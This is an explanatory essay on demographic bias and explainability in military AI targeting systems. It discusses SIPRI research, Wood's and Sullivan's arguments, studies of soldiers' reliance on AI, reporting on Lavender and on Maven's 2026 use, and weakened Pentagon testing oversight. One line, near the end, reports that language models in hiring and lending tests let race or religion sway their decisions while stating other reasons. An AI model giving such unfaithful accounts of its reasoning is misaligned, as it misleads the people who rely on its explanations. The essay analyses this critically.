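Some bias in military systems is deliberate. For example, engineers may build a weapon to recognise one type of enemy tank and ignore everything else. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposes reserving the term "bias" for skewed performance that makes a system behave differently, without justification, depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. The paper attributes this bias to inequalities in society, developers' choices about data and algorithms, and use in circumstances that the developers did not foresee. For example, software trained on Western churches to recognise protected buildings may not recognise places of worship elsewhere.

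SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how a biased system can harm civilians by mistaking them for threats or failing to detect them.

A system is most likely to mistake people for threats when the enemy wears no uniform, because developers then have to choose proxies for being a fighter. One possible proxy is using a prepaid phone. Bruun and Bo, writing about the SIPRI research on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), point out that prepaid phones may also be common among migrant workers.

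| | District A | District B, with many migrant workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fighters with prepaid phones | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Civilians with prepaid phones | 49 of 980 (5%) | 490 of 980 (50%) |
| Fighters among all prepaid users | 16 of 65 (25%) | 16 of 506 (3%) |

A real system would combine the phone with other clues, but those can mislead too. Groups of young men carrying weapons may be fighters, hunters or guests at a celebration. People with some disabilities may shout or fail to respond to a command, and software trained on few examples of this behaviour may classify it as hostile.

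Failures to detect civilians usually begin with gaps in the data. If the training images include no wheelchair users, the software may not detect a wheelchair user near the target. Software that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity will miss people without phones. Old data can also lead to undercounting. SIPRI notes that people with disabilities make up around 16% of a population in peacetime but up to 30% during a conflict, so a model based on pre-war data may underestimate their number during the war, when the error is most dangerous. A commander who relies on the result will expect an attack to harm fewer civilians than it will.

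### What an explanation could show an operator

An explanation has a reasonable chance of exposing a mistaken threat assessment. If the screen shows that a man's prepaid phone accounts for much of his score, an operator who knows the district can object that half the civilians there have one. But the explanation would look the same, and be true, in both districts of the example, so the operator has to know already that prepaid phones are common among local civilians to see the problem.

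An explanation of a system's output also has to include any proxy the system relied on. Press accounts suggest that some military systems show much less. The NZ Herald describes Lavender, a machine-learning tool used by the Israeli military, as giving a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. From the score alone, an operator could not tell whether it was based on intercepted messages or on the kind of phone the person owns.

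Civilians the software fails to detect are much harder to reveal through explanations, because most explanations start from an output. Suppose the software draws boxes around three of the four civilians near a building but misses the fourth, who is in a wheelchair. It could explain all three boxes faithfully, and the operator would still learn nothing about the fourth person. An operator watching live video might notice that person, but the explanations would not have helped. The same problem affects hospital alerts that list contributing factors only for the patients they flag.

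Testing before use is a better way to find this kind of bias. Engineers can show the detector pictures of people in wheelchairs and count how many people it misses. SIPRI reports that some technical experts think it is impossible to audit machine-learning systems adequately because they are black boxes. This makes it much harder to trace the cause of a bias, but to count missed people, engineers only need suitable pictures and permission to run the model.

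Results are harder to check in the field than in a hospital, which can find out later who developed sepsis. An army may never learn who was inside a building it destroyed. This makes testing and good data before deployment more important. SIPRI therefore recommends using data that represents the place where the system will operate and telling users what the data contains. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. However, collecting more local data can mean more surveillance of the people the data is supposed to protect.

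### Wood's argument against relying on explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations have less value in war than many officials and researchers expect:

1. Many autonomous weapons use no AI, or AI so simple that explaining it is trivial.
2. To use a weapon responsibly, soldiers need to predict when it will work and when it won't, but they do not need to know why.
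3. Explanations of opaque systems mainly help the engineers who design and repair them. Soldiers have little time to read them in combat, and a weapon operating without supervision has no reader at all.
4. Explanations can create false confidence, both in the system and in people who have had too little training with it.
5. So armed forces should use explanations mainly in development and repair, and rely in the field on people who know their particular system well.

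Older weapons support the first premise. An anti-radiation missile steers towards the radio signals of a radar station, so people can understand its choice of target without a heatmap. But this is weak evidence about the systems that raise concerns about demographic bias, which search large amounts of data for people and buildings to attack.

Even a narrow, well-tested system can become unpredictable. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries were largely automated, which conditioned their operators to trust the system's output. According to a later Pentagon task force, operators could not challenge the sensor data once conditions no longer matched what the system assumed.

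Wood supports the second premise with a comparison to combat dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but its handler learns when it is likely to misbehave. A stranger with a written guide to the dog's habits would be much worse at predicting this. Wood mentions a pet, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing that only the family can tell apart.

The comparison with dogs is persuasive for faults that a handler can see. A handler finds out immediately when a dog bites the wrong person. But the crew of a targeting system may never find out that a man the system flagged was a migrant worker, so long experience could increase their trust without improving their predictions. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to miss some real targets rather than attack civilians. If they don't, familiarity with the system protects civilians much less.

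The third premise agrees with much of the medical evidence, in which explanations have been more useful to developers looking for faults than to doctors making decisions. Wood adds that explanations prepared in advance would not solve the problem for weapons that operate alone. A list of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out situations the weapon might meet.

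Wood's worry about false confidence is plausible but less well supported. Soldiers who see explanations on one system may assume they can operate another, and officials may treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a weapon acceptable. Experiments have found that explanations sometimes increase reliance on bad advice. Wood still thinks engineers should use explainable AI as much as possible.

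### The case from the law of targeting

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues for making explainability a priority again in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The argument rests on three principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct attacks at fighters and military objects, not civilians.
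- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.
- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

Sullivan argues that a commander cannot properly apply any of these to a recommendation whose basis is unknown. A US Navy handbook says that soldiers judging whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant available facts. This is difficult if the facts are inside a model. It is also difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led the system to select it and how that information was weighed.

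Only one of those last two requirements calls for explaining the network. Suppose a system recommends a house as a target because of an intercepted call and a satellite photograph. An operator who can open both can check the target without understanding the model. An exact description of the network's arithmetic, without the call or the photograph, would be far less useful. Much of what the law requires is therefore traceability, a record that connects a recommendation to its sources.

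Sullivan's argument is stronger for proportionality. Weighing lives against military advantage is a judgement, and a commander who accepts a model's output without knowing how it balanced the two has in effect handed that judgement to the model. Germany holds that "no abstract calculations [are] possible" in assessing military advantage. This seems a better argument for leaving the decision to people than for making a network's calculation explainable.

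Wood notes that both the ICRC and the US Defense Department name explainability as a factor in developing and using military AI responsibly. Bruun and Bo, whose post is not a statement of the ICRC's position, put more emphasis on representative data and several layers of human checking. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) supports a moratorium until, among other conditions, states require explainability and traceability in all military AI systems.

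Users have a duty to check a target regardless of what the software displays. SIPRI argues that they breach the obligation to take precautions if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias and further verifying the target. Negligence may be enough to establish a breach, without proof that they intended harm.

### Experiments with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel to test a common assumption in the debate, that soldiers will accept whatever a computer recommends. The researchers built a detailed replica of a real targeting system and asked participants to decide whether to approve strikes.

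*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

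The "explainable AI" in this study may have been closer to traceability than to an account of the model's computation. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), the added information was three points of source data. Participants could have judged such data for themselves, and according to the study's abstract, the explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations.

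The main result concerns whether people accept an AI's recommendations, not whether they detect bias in them. Removing people's reluctance to follow an AI is an improvement if its recommendations are sound, but could lead to more wrongful strikes if it tends to mistake migrant workers for fighters. To find out whether the explanations protect civilians, researchers would have to include biased recommendations and measure whether participants rejected those more often than the sound ones.

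In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly soldiers. Each cadet controlled a simulated remote weapon and decided in each of 12 films whether to shoot. The person might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for example, and labels resembling those of image-recognition software were correct, incorrect or absent.

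Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves. The result is some reassurance that people won't follow a wrong label when they can check it against the film, though a study of 81 people could miss a small effect. It is less relevant to someone who approves a target from a score based on phone records, since that person has no film to check the score against.

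Press reports from Gaza describe far less caution than in these experiments. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. Officers estimated the error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of the reporting.

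Both accounts could be accurate. In an experiment, participants consider a few hypothetical strikes and know that researchers will examine their answers. Reviewers in a war may see hundreds of recommendations under pressure from commanders, and may come to trust a system that has seemed right before. Shereshevsky describes the experimental evidence as a single study with clear limitations and calls for research into the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

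### The scale of AI-supported targeting in 2026

The pressure on reviewers has probably grown. Kane and Chaudhry report that in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, the military used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the platform, says it has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

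US intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, an average of one every 3.6 seconds. Many people could share that work, which would allow more time for each decision. But someone would still have to read every explanation, and checking its sources takes longer than reading it.

The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system has changed since then, and no public figure shows whether it now matches human analysts. A single average also would not show whether Maven does much worse on some kinds of objects, such as religious buildings of an unfamiliar style.

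Explanations also depend on the information the system receives. During the campaign, a US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to broader failures in the targeting system, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete AI error. If a system relies on outdated records, a faithful explanation of its output could give reasons that were once correct but no longer are. The date of each source might be more useful to a reviewer than how much the source contributed to the score.

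With a language model now involved, a system can also write a fluent justification for each target. This text deserves particular caution because, in the hiring and lending tests described earlier, race or religion changed language models' decisions, but the models gave other reasons.

Explaining an AI's recommendations does not address concerns about how quickly it finds targets. Shereshevsky argues that armies have often attacked fewer lawful targets than they could have, partly because finding targets took so long. An AI that finds 50 a day removes this limit and could lead to far more destruction, even if every recommendation is correct and unbiased. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and it is unclear how much less destructive recent wars would have been without AI.

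### What military policy requires

Policies on military AI mention bias and transparency more often than they set tests for them. In its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Blanchard and Bruun quote, the Pentagon promises to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". A British defence policy paper from 2022 identifies discriminatory outcomes from biased algorithms or skewed data as a particular concern. Neither passage specifies how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable.

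NATO's first AI strategy had a principle called "Explainability and Traceability", which required AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan notes that the revised strategy reaffirms the original principles but sets no goals for achieving explainability. The US-led political declaration on military AI, adopted in 2023, commits states to transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but it does not mention explainability and is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

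Allied governments have shown more interest in bias during international talks on autonomous weapons. Nine countries, including Canada and Germany, warned in a joint 2024 paper that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". According to SIPRI, the final documents from such talks have not reflected these concerns.

Recent US policy prioritizes speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including those for testing. It is therefore unclear how firmly the department's earlier promises about bias still bind it in practice. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders work on standard testing methods, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it does not make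 a particular office responsible for ensuring these qualities or direct funding to that work.

The offices that might do the work have shrunk. The Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The unit responsible for AI governance began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff. Congress has authorised a place to test AI systems, a team to evaluate them and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.
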